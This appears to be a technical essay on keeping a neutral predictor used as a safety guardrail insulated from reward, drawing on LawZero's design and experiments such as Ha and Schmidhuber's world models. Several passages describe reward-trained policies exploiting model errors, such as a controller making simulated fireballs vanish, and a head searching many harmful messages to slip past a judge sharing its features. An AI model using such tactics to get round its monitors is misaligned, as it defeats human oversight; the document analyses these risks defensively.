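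A predictor that has to answer any question shouldn't discard facts because they don't affect reward. This is especially important for a guardrail, whose job includes catching harms that the agent's reward leaves out. If the reward counts only parcels delivered, a backbone shaped by it is most likely to discard information about a child in the corridor, which the guardrail would need. The guardrail might correctly report high uncertainty, and cautious rules could then block the action. But it would also be uncertain about many safe actions, and developers would be under pressure to relax the rules.

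LawZero's two descriptions of neutrality differ on whether training can give extra weight to predicting reward. Bengio and colleagues forbid training signals that depend on the consequences of deploying an answer. The error in predicting a past reward doesn't depend on those consequences, so their rule allows training on it. Fornasiere and colleagues require training to stay the same whatever someone might want the predictions to bring about. If the reward expresses what the developer wants, giving its prediction extra weight breaks that rule. The second, stricter rule seems better for a shared backbone, because losing facts that don't help predict reward wouldn't show up as bias or poor calibration.

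A neutral predictor can still learn about rewards. A user's five-star rating of an answer is a fact, and a predictor trained on records of the world should be able to learn it. The problem in the λ example was the extra weight on one fact. A developer who needs accurate reward predictions for an agent can put a stop-gradient in front of the reward head or give that head its own small encoder.

Blocking the reward-prediction loss can leave the backbone without information that no other loss supplies, such as the household robot's battery level. In LunarLander, the current observation and action explained only 29% of the variation in reward, partly because the simulator uses internal flags, which the player can't see, to determine whether the craft has crashed or come to rest. Here too, the developer could train the backbone to predict those events instead of the score.

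Kwon and colleagues do something similar for harm, although they also keep the reward-prediction loss. Their world model learns to predict the immediate cost of each action, and the loss from this prediction trains the shared encoder. In a guardrail, giving extra weight to harm is easier to defend than giving it to the agent's success, but it still favours the harms that somebody thought to record.

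## Influence that needs no gradient: data, generated reasoning and checkpoint choice

Reward can shape a shared backbone even when no reward-trained loss sends it a gradient. A reward-trained policy may determine what data the backbone receives, and an explanation generator may determine which statements it learns about. Developers may also keep whichever finished copy gives the best results. In all three cases, the backbone's updates come only from prediction losses, so checking the gradients won't reveal the influence.

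### Data that a policy gathers

Suppose a delivery robot can take a north or a south corridor, and a predictor has to learn how often each one is blocked. The true rates are 20% in the north and 60% in the south. The robot makes 1,000 trips, and its policy chooses the corridor each time. The typical errors below are the standard errors of a simple count, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is a corridor's true rate and n is the number of trips that take it.

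| Corridor the reward favours | Trips north | Trips south | Typical error, north | Typical error, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 990 | 10 | 1.3 points | 15.5 points |
| Neither | 500 | 500 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| South | 10 | 990 | 12.6 points | 1.6 points |

None of these estimates is biased, because the robot meets a blockage on an average of 20% of trips north whether it makes 10 trips or 990. But the reward changes where the predictor is accurate. With only ten trips north, there is an 11% chance that the robot never meets a blockage, in which case a predictor that uses raw counts would estimate zero risk. A Bayesian predictor that initially treats every rate as equally likely would estimate 1/12, or about 8%. It would be suitably cautious, but it would still have little information about the north corridor.

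The predictions are biased when the backbone lacks the capacity to represent the two corridors separately. If it outputs the same feature for both, the prediction head can give only one rate, and its loss is lowest at the average over all trips. When the reward leads to 99% of trips going north, that average is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 60% = 20.4%, which understates the south's 60% risk. When 99% go south instead, the average is 59.6%, which overstates the north's 20% risk. Training on more trips in the same proportions wouldn't correct either error.

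Rare situations contribute little to the total loss, so features that help only there receive little training. The shared layers therefore tend to specialise in whatever the policy visits, even if the backbone is large and could easily tell two corridors apart. In FoAViS, for example, the backbone came to specialise in the glimpses its own policy chose.

A simple count can also be biased if the policy reacts to earlier results. Suppose the north corridor has a 20% chance of being blocked on each trip, and the robot makes a second and final trip only if the first was clear. With probability 0.2, the first trip is blocked and the estimated blockage rate is 100%. With probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, only the second trip is blocked and the estimate is 50%. Otherwise the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.2 × 100% + 0.16 × 50% = 28%, which is higher than the true rate because a blockage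 on the first trip stops the robot from collecting data that could have lowered the estimate.

A guardrail's outputs can influence the data it later observes, even without a reward-trained policy. If it overestimates the risk of a safe action and blocks it, nobody sees the action turn out well, so the error goes uncorrected. When it underestimates a risk, the action goes ahead and any accidents provide a correction. Overestimates will therefore tend to last longer.

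Freezing the backbone before the policy starts gathering data prevents this influence for as long as the freeze lasts. A stop-gradient doesn't, because it lets the backbone keep learning from new data, which is its advantage over freezing. The developer can instead reserve part of the data collection for a policy that ignores reward, or weight each trip by the inverse of the policy's probability of choosing it, much as dividing by priority corrects prioritised replay. With this weighting, a trip south in the first row of the table would count 99 times as much as a trip north, and the shared estimate would be about 40% whichever corridor the reward favoured. But giving ten trips more weight doesn't add evidence beyond those ten trips, and weighting can't help with a corridor that the policy never enters.

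Smolyanskiy and Shock collected their LunarLander recordings from two pilots who took turns, and deliberately included near-misses and crashes as well as clean landings. The average return in the training set was −38.2, far below the +200 of a perfect landing. Recordings of expert pilots alone would have contained few crashes to learn from.

Bengio and colleagues require that the dataset, as it grows, reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all observable facts could. Data from a policy that never moves south may not meet this requirement. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to make the finished Predictor cause a particular effect, and they exclude such attacks from their analysis. The Predictor isn't meant to gather data itself. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit past observations equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive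 to run an experiment that would decide between them. Other companies' reward-trained agents could still have produced some of the records it learns from.

### How the Explainer's statements train the Predictor

LawZero's design also uses generated text to train the Predictor. Most entries in the dataset record only who claimed what, so the Predictor learns about the truth of those claims through the latent statements the Explainer proposes.

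The Explainer can also propose a structure for combining these statements, such as a chain. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the statements, and gradients flow from the training loss through those probabilities into the Predictor's weights. If a record reports that someone claimed x, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include "x is true" among its proposals.

They don't give a formula for this loss, but a standard latent-variable model shows how it could work. Take the record "a trade magazine reported that the new filter works". Suppose the Predictor gives the filter a probability p = 0.5 of working, and gives the magazine a probability of 0.6 of printing the report if the filter works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The probability of the record is then

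0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

and the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The gradient on p is −(0.6 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −1, so training raises p. If the magazine were equally likely to print the report either way, the gradient on p would be zero, because the report would be no evidence about the filter.

The same statement can help explain many other records, such as laboratory tests and customer complaints, and each record affects the statement's probability. Bengio and colleagues expect this to tie the statement to the facts. A Predictor that interpreted "the filter works" as "people say the filter works" would explain the laboratory tests badly.

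Fornasiere and colleagues say only that the Explainer's own training teaches it to propose causal mechanisms in a form that people can inspect. If LawZero's rule for components that select tools also applied to the Explainer, training would reward statements that bring the Predictor's probabilities closer to their target. Hu and colleagues' sampler had a similar reward.

### If outcomes trained the Explainer

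If a developer rewarded the Explainer for user approval, that approval would influence which statements the Predictor learns about, even if no gradient from the reward reached the Predictor. The two could even be separate networks, because only text passes between them.

For example, a manufacturer announces that its own filter works. The Explainer has to propose "the filter works", but it is free to leave out "the manufacturer exaggerates". If the filter works, the manufacturer says so with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, an honest manufacturer still says so with probability 0.1, and one that exaggerates does so with probability 0.9. With even odds on exaggeration, the announcement has a probability of 0.5 when the filter fails. With even odds on the filter beforehand, the chance that it works is

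0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) = 64%

A Predictor with no training on exaggeration might treat every manufacturer as honest and calculate 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. People who have just bought the filter may well prefer that answer, and an Explainer trained to please them could learn never to mention exaggeration.

The Predictor would still estimate whether each statement is true, so the Explainer couldn't establish the manufacturer's honesty just by generating a statement that asserts it. This is a good protection after training if the Predictor is neutral. But during training, the Explainer's statements help shape the Predictor that evaluates them, so the Predictor may not be neutral.

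The training target wouldn't change either. Bengio and colleagues require an objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, which depends only on the prior and the dataset. A Predictor that reached this minimum would answer 64% whatever the Explainer had proposed. But their main safety theorem is meant for Predictors that are still some way from the minimum, and the choice of statements could affect which errors remain in those Predictors. Bengio and colleagues also require that training give enough weight to questions about harm, and that shuffling future consequences not change the weight on any training question. If the Explainer's proposals count as training questions, choosing them by how users react would probably violate the second requirement.

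A fixed dataset would be only a partial safeguard. It stops the results of deployed answers from becoming new records during a run, but it doesn't cover the Explainer's statements, which aren't records. An Explainer that learns from live users would bring in information about outcomes that the dataset was supposed to keep out. LawZero's ban on consequence-dependent signals, read literally, covers this case because it applies to the whole update rule. A developer could avoid the problem by training the Explainer on outcomes only after the Predictor's weights are final, or by using a different Explainer while the Predictor is training.

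### What a consistency penalty catches

LawZero's training objective is also meant to penalise inconsistent probabilities. For any statement z, the law of total probability requires

P(y) = P(z) × P(y | z) + P(not z) × P(y | not z)

In the earlier drug example, the statement about the target enzyme led to a 69% chance that the trial would succeed. A consistent Predictor would also reach 69% from any other statement, so the Explainer couldn't raise the estimate through its choice of statement. An inconsistent Predictor might reach 62% from one statement and 76% from another, and an Explainer rewarded for higher estimates would learn to propose the statement that led to 76%.

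*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured how close seven current language models come to this consistency without LawZero's training. Each model read a short set of records, such as a news source's track record or a machine's inspection log. In separate calls, it then gave the probability of an event, the probability of each possible hidden fact behind it, and the probability of the event given each of those facts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent. The probability they gave directly for the event differed from the one calculated from their other answers by less than two percentage points on average. The average gap for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was 0.37 in log-odds, which is about the difference between 10% and 7%.

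Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency. Four of the models showed persistent inconsistency. Most of it varied from item to item, and the overall biases were small and differed in direction between models. Errors like these would partly cancel over many queries. But an Explainer that picked statements for the answers they led to could push all the errors in the same direction, producing the coordinated pattern that LawZero's safety argument treats as rare. Potash didn't test this, and differences between items don't show how much the answer to a single question depends on the statement chosen.

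A model's answers can be consistent and still inaccurate. When a model's two answers nearly agreed, its direct answer was off by 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds on average, depending on the model. Some of this error was unavoidable, because many items used words such as "usually" in place of numbers. In every model, larger gaps between the two answers went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of that relation is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

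The gap also doesn't show which answer to correct. On inconsistent items, the direct answers had the larger average error for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the assembled answers did for Claude Haiku 5.5. A penalty that only pulls the two together could move a good answer towards a bad one. It also wouldn't correct a Predictor that gives 90% for the filter by every method because exaggeration never came up in its training.

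### A stop-gradient between past and future

Bengio and colleagues suggest one more safeguard, a stop-gradient between explanations of the past and predictions of the future:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here Q_past covers all of the Predictor Q's outputs about the dataset Dₙ and its causes, and Q_future covers its outputs about later events. Suppose past records have led the Predictor to give a bank a 95% chance of being solvent. Its forecast of a bank run can use that 95%, but no gradient from the forecast's loss can pass back through that estimate. This is meant to prevent the Predictor from learning a belief about the past because of what that belief implies for the future.

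Shared layers weaken this separation. If one network computes both kinds of answer, the future loss still trains the shared weights, which changes the answers about the past. A stop-gradient on the 95% blocks only the path through that number, just as a stop-gradient on z did not protect w from a head that used w directly. To block every path, the developer would have to use separate weights for the two kinds of answer, or update the shared weights only on the past loss. Bengio and colleagues say they haven't yet analysed whether their construction satisfies the formal version of consequence invariance.

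### Choosing among finished backbones

Suppose developers train 1,000 backbones purely on prediction, attach a reward-trained head to each, and keep the backbone whose head earns the most reward. Choosing one backbone from 1,000 conveys at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information about the reward. Gradient training can convey far more. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reward training on 10,000 maths problems supplies up to 320,000 bits.

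Ten bits can still matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues' main theorem has the form

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. Choosing the best of N finished candidates adds a factor of at most N, because the winner can be dangerous only if at least one candidate is. If C × R were one in a billion, the best of 1,000 would be dangerous with a probability of at most one in a million.

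Repeated choices multiply this factor. If the developers train 1,000 new variants of the winner and choose again, then repeat the process once more, the factor is 1,000³, or a billion, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Together, the three choices convey only 30 bits, far less than gradient training does.

The factor is a worst case. For a more ordinary case, suppose backbones trained from different seeds differ slightly in their risk estimates, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, and those that underestimate risk most earn the most reward. The highest-reward backbone of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. Its log-odds are then 0.32 too low, so it estimates a 10% risk as 7.5%. If the developers unfreeze that backbone, train 1,000 versions that vary around it by the same amount, and choose again by reward, the error grows. After ten such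 cycles, the log-odds are about 3.2 too low, slightly more than the shift that let a 10% risk pass the guardrail in the adapter example.

Distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce an old one's answers, would pass this bias on even if the new network started from random weights. Further prediction training between checkpoint choices would counteract it wherever the data contain enough evidence about the risk. The drift is therefore most likely for rare harms, because the data contain little evidence about them.

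In practice, noise makes selection less efficient because the best score is partly luck. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained policies inside their LunarLander world model and picked the best of 20 checkpoints by average return over 100 test landings. The selected checkpoint averaged +217 on those landings but only +190 on 100 new ones. A policy trained in the real simulator and chosen the same way dropped from +193 to +184.

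### LawZero's rules on datasets and checkpoints

Consequence invariance already rules out choosing a Predictor by the reward it brings. Bengio and colleagues add that each training run uses a fixed dataset, and that developers may choose among the run's checkpoints (saved copies) only with measures computed from that dataset. Later observations of what a deployed answer led to may enter a larger dataset for a later run, as ordinary records with their source and date, but they may not affect the current run. No update in the current run can therefore favour a Predictor for steering which data people collect next.

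The code around the Predictor may still take consequences into account, for example by preferring the candidate answer with the lower predicted harm. These choices must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, and they don't change the Predictor's weights.

The rule on checkpoints could lead to worse planning in an agent that plans with its predictor. In Smolyanskiy and Shock's LunarLander experiments, the error on held-out recordings kept falling while the planner got worse. In one run, the planner's average return rose to +153 and then collapsed as the held-out error continued to improve. Of five runs they compared, the one with the worst held-out error late in training had by far the best returns. The most promising of their 108 offline statistics had a correlation of 0.82 with planning results in the first 17 runs, but −0.17 and −0.09 with the two measures of planning results in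 12 new runs. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend choosing a predictor with a small number of real test flights instead. LawZero's rule would not allow developers to do this, because a flight's score is a consequence of acting on the predictions.

One way to stay within the rules would be to record the test flights, add them to the dataset for a later run, and score each new checkpoint by how well it predicts them. Some evidence suggests this wouldn't be enough. When Smolyanskiy and Shock compared the world model's estimates with what happened during real flights, its errors near the ground grew over training in both healthy and failing runs. But they used only ten flights per checkpoint, so a larger test might find a difference between the two. The rule should be less of a handicap for a predictor that only answers questions, since its task is closer to what the held-out error measures.

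### What a later run can inherit

Outcomes aren't neutral data, even when they are admitted as ordinary records. In the earlier bank-run example, the announcement set off the run. If the next dataset records the run but not the announcement, the next Predictor will infer that the bank was weaker than it was. Recording both lets it learn that the announcement played a part. Bengio and colleagues therefore train the Predictor to treat a released answer as an intervention in the world. They suggest setting up small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the data.

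Reward can also influence the probabilistic model through the selection of its training records. If a company logs an outcome only when a customer complains, each record may be true and correctly attributed, but the collection as a whole reflects what customers wanted.

The design starts the Predictor from random weights. If every run does so, one backbone's weights don't directly influence the next's. A developer who starts from the previous backbone to save money also keeps the effects of whatever shaped it. Reusing an Explainer trained using outcomes would carry its choice of statements into a new Predictor, even one that starts from random weights.

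Developers also learn from each release, and will probably keep the architectures and settings behind successful products and drop the others. Bengio and colleagues say in their general description of the design that deployment outcomes should not shape the selection of future Predictors, but their formal requirement covers only a single training process. Picking one of eight designs after each release conveys at most 3 bits, so ten releases could convey up to 30 bits, about as many as the three rounds of choosing one backbone in 1,000.

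## What a reward-trained head can do with features it cannot change

If a developer closes all of these paths, the backbone's weights will be the same under any reward function. This insulation guarantees that the predictor's answers stay the same. It doesn't guarantee two other things the whole system needs to be safe, which are that the features contain nothing a reward-trained head could put to harmful use and that the head's mistakes are independent of the predictor's.

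### The same answers to different questions

Attaching a policy head leaves the predictor's probability for every question unchanged, provided that the developer keeps reward training from changing the backbone or the prediction head, and keeps the policy head's output from altering the features the prediction head receives.

But the policy can still change which situations come up. Suppose the predictor is wrong in 1% of ordinary situations and 30% of unusual ones, and one situation in 100 is unusual. Its overall error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%. If a reward-trained policy then leads the system into unusual situations half the time, the error rate rises to 15.5%, even though the predictor's output in any given situation is the same as before.

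### Goals in the features

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a language model learns how people pursue goals through language when it learns to predict human text. To predict how a fraudster's email continues, for example, the model has to represent what the fraudster wants, what the victim believes and which lie is likely to come next.

A reward-trained head can use frozen features for purposes other than prediction. Suppose the backbone takes a draft message as input and outputs a feature t that represents how much the recipient would trust the sender. The value of t is 0.2 for an honest request for money and 0.9 for a message that impersonates the recipient's bank. A prediction head can use t to forecast accurately whether the recipient will pay. A policy head rewarded for each payment needs only a positive weight on t to score the impersonation above the honest request.

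Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. An insulated backbone can supply much of the intelligence, while reward gives the head a goal and the developer gives it actions to take. The researchers don't consider a language model that only predicts text to be goal-directed as a predictor, but say that reinforcement learning, instruction tuning or the surrounding software can easily make it so. Since training 13 parameters was enough to change a model's behaviour substantially, a small head might need little training to make a system goal-directed. That is an inference, though, because those parameters acted inside the network, and a head receives only the network's output.

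Bengio and colleagues rule out starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model because their safety guarantees depend on the Predictor learning from enough data that separates facts from claims. They allow experiments that fine-tune a pretrained model with their objective and data, because these could provide evidence about the approach's safety and accuracy. Such experiments would be much cheaper, but a bad result would be hard to interpret, since the cause could be the objective or what the model had already learned from human text.

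The problem remains even if training starts from random weights, because the finished Predictor still has to forecast what people and AI agents will do. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest Predictor to model other agents' planning and deception. They also argue that one could in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction from it by asking how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. The Predictor would therefore still have the information needed to imitate a manipulative writer, even if it never answers a factual question manipulatively.

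Restricting what users can ask wouldn't restrict a head, because a head attached to the backbone reads the features directly. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest blocking questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor isn't, but their analysis doesn't cover the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

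### Ha and Schmidhuber's world model

An early experiment shows how a head can exploit the mistakes of a model it can't change. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built game-playing agents from three separately trained parts. A vision model compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers. A memory model predicts the next compressed frame from the current one and the player's action, using a hidden state that it carries from step to step. A controller chooses actions using weighted sums of the compressed frame and the hidden state.

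In a car-racing game, the vision and memory models learned from 10,000 recordings of random play, with no information about reward. Together they had about 4.8 million weights, while the controller had 867. An evolution strategy trained the controller by trying many sets of weights and searching around the ones that scored best. The vision and memory models were insulated from reward because no reward gradient reached them and no reward-trained policy had gathered their data.

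Features learned purely for prediction were evidently useful for earning reward, even to a single-layer controller. The controller averaged 632 points with only the compressed frame as input and 906 when it also received the memory model's hidden state. A score of 900 counts as solving the game.

The second experiment used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The reward was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counted as solving the task. This time the controller trained entirely inside the memory model, which simulated the game and predicted whether the player died.

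In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't have that effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy can score well by visiting situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. They add that the controller could read the memory model's entire hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

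They then varied the temperature, which controls how random the simulation is. Above 1, unlikely events become more common, and below 1 they become rarer. The table gives average survival times, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
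| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller got a nearly perfect score in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the simulated monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the player did, so the controller could have scored well without finding a trick. A common way to apply temperature is to raise each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescale the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 20% chance of firing, a temperature of 0.1 reduces it to about one in a million, and the controller has nothing to learn from. A temperature of 1.15 raises the original 20% chance to 23%.

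More randomness also makes tricks less reliable. Suppose a trick works only if the model responds in a particular way ten times in a row. If each response has a 99% chance, the trick succeeds about 90% of the time, but if added randomness lowers that chance to 80%, it succeeds only about 11% of the time. Moving out of a fireball's path still works when the path varies a little, so training favours real dodging. At a temperature of 1.30, the simulated game became so hard that the controller learned less, although its results in the real game also varied less.

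The added randomness didn't correct the model's errors. Finding that 1.15 worked best required testing the controllers in the real game. Testing under real conditions is much riskier when the task is to prevent serious harm.

### Exploiting newer and better models

Today's learned simulators generate realistic video, but policies can still exploit their errors. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) reports that an earlier robot world model, Ctrl-World, often predicted that a policy would succeed when it failed in the real world from the same starting view. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), a policy that started from imitation improved inside a learned model when its actions could differ only moderately from the imitated ones. With a looser limit, it did worse than imitation alone, which is consistent with it exploiting the model's errors.

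Careful design can limit these errors. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside a video model. They started some imagined attempts near difficult moments, so that errors had less time to build up. They trained the video model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy and later updated it with 1,000 attempts by the improved one. Starting from a policy with little initial training on examples, they raised the average success rate on a set of simulated tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that also trained inside a learned model reached 50.9% and made no progress on the longest tasks.

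*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also updates the world model in this way. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that this helps because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy visits. But the new data come from a reward-trained policy, so training the world model on them conflicts with insulation. A developer who refuses all such data keeps the backbone insulated but leaves it inaccurate where the policy now operates. Saving the data for a later training run, as LawZero's rules allow, would still let the policy influence the next predictor.

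A more accurate model reduces the problem but usually can't eliminate it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. For example, policy A might really earn 10 and policy B 8, while the model predicts 7 for A and 9 for B. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, such a pair exists unless the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same score. This holds even among policies that are close to the best. If a small change to a policy raises its score in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form such a pair.

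The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a large reversal becomes possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of what happens next, and ε the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. The safe planning horizon is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many situations and actions. It proves that a misranked pair exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The paper concedes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter much for safety.

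### When the judge reads the same features

These errors matter more when the predictor has to judge the head's proposals, as the estimator judges the generator's in LawZero's design. If both use features from the same backbone, they can make the same mistakes. Suppose the backbone outputs identical features for a bottle of water and a bottle of bleach. A policy head may then choose the bleach to fill a glass, and a judge that relies on those features can't detect the error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in automated evaluators, which can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess if they discard the information that separates them.

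Suppose a policy proposes 50 harmful actions and an independent judge misses one in ten of them, so five get through. Now suppose errors in the shared features cause 30 of the 50, and a judge that reads those features misses all 30. If it also misses one in ten of the other 20, 32 get through. An independent judge that missed one in five would let through only ten, so a less accurate judge can offer more protection if its errors are independent.

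*GreenWAM* (2026) provides some evidence of shared mistakes in a robot model that predicts video and chooses actions. Its designers reviewed 20 failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In the familiar scenes, the model had correctly predicted 19 of the failures, such as a block that the gripper never released. A judge that compared the predicted video with the instructions could have caught nearly all of them. In the altered scenes, 13 failures came from how the policy perceived the scene. Either the predicted video differed from what happened, or the robot grasped the wrong object, as the model had predicted.

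A judge using the same features would probably have missed many of those 13. But the sample is small, and this model doesn't directly test a frozen backbone because it learned prediction and action together. Sharing features can also spread improvements. Continuing to train the model on video prediction while it learned to act raised success in altered scenes by 8%, with no change in familiar ones.

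Even an independent judge can let a harmful proposal through if the head submits enough of them. If the judge misses each harmful proposal with a probability of 0.1, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Shared features could make the search more efficient, because the head has access to much of what determines the judge's answer. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, warns that training a policy with gradients through a world model can be efficient but makes the policy more vulnerable to the model's errors.

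This search also makes LawZero's chatbot example less reassuring. The example required 10,000 underestimates of risk, but if the Predictor misses one harmful message in 100, a head that tries a million of them will get about 10,000 through by chance. The Predictor's errors don't have to be coordinated, because the head can select the messages that exploit them. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their safety argument, so their theorem doesn't cover this case. A developer can make this search harder by limiting attempts, recording every refusal and never training the head on the judge's verdicts.

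### Sharing, copying or training separately

A developer can have both components share one frozen backbone, give each its own copy of one pretrained network, or train two networks independently. The table assumes networks with seven billion weights.

| | Shared frozen backbone | Two copies | Independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training runs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weights in memory | 7 billion | 14 billion | 14 billion |
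| Errors in common | All errors in the features | Nearly all at first, fewer if later training changes them | Mainly those caused by similar data or methods |
| Checking insulation | Weights, gradients, attention masks and stored features | Mainly the predictor's weights and training history | Mainly the predictor's weights and training history |

Sharing a frozen backbone needs the least computation because the backbone can process each input once for both components. Sharing makes most sense when a missed error would do little harm, or when something other than the predictor checks the head's actions. For example, a head that decides where a camera should look could reasonably share a backbone with a model that recognises objects. If the head is a single layer, an auditor can also list the features the head uses most, although it may be hard to tell what each feature represents.

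Two copies are a good choice when the acting component has to learn features that the original network lacks. Reward can train every layer of one copy while the other stays frozen, which avoids the performance limits of a fixed backbone without a second pre-training run. Comparing the copies' weights and answers shows what reward changed. But the copies' errors aren't independent, because both start from the same network. If the original network confuses bleach with water, both copies will too until further training corrects one of them.

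Independent networks cost the most, but they're the best choice when a missed warning could cause severe harm. Bengio and colleagues describe one arrangement that they fit, where the surrounding software consults both an untrusted agent and a Predictor that acts as a guardrail. The agent could be an existing language model, while the developer trains the Predictor from scratch. The two networks could still make some of the same errors, since both would learn from much of the same human writing, and both might miss a danger that nobody had written about.

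Developers can measure this overlap. Suppose the agent misjudges 50 of 1,000 test cases and the guardrail misjudges 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about five cases. If both are wrong in 30, the guardrail misses 60% of the agent's mistakes, although its overall error rate is 10%. The test cases should include situations that the agent reaches after reward training, since the overlap in familiar situations may be much smaller.
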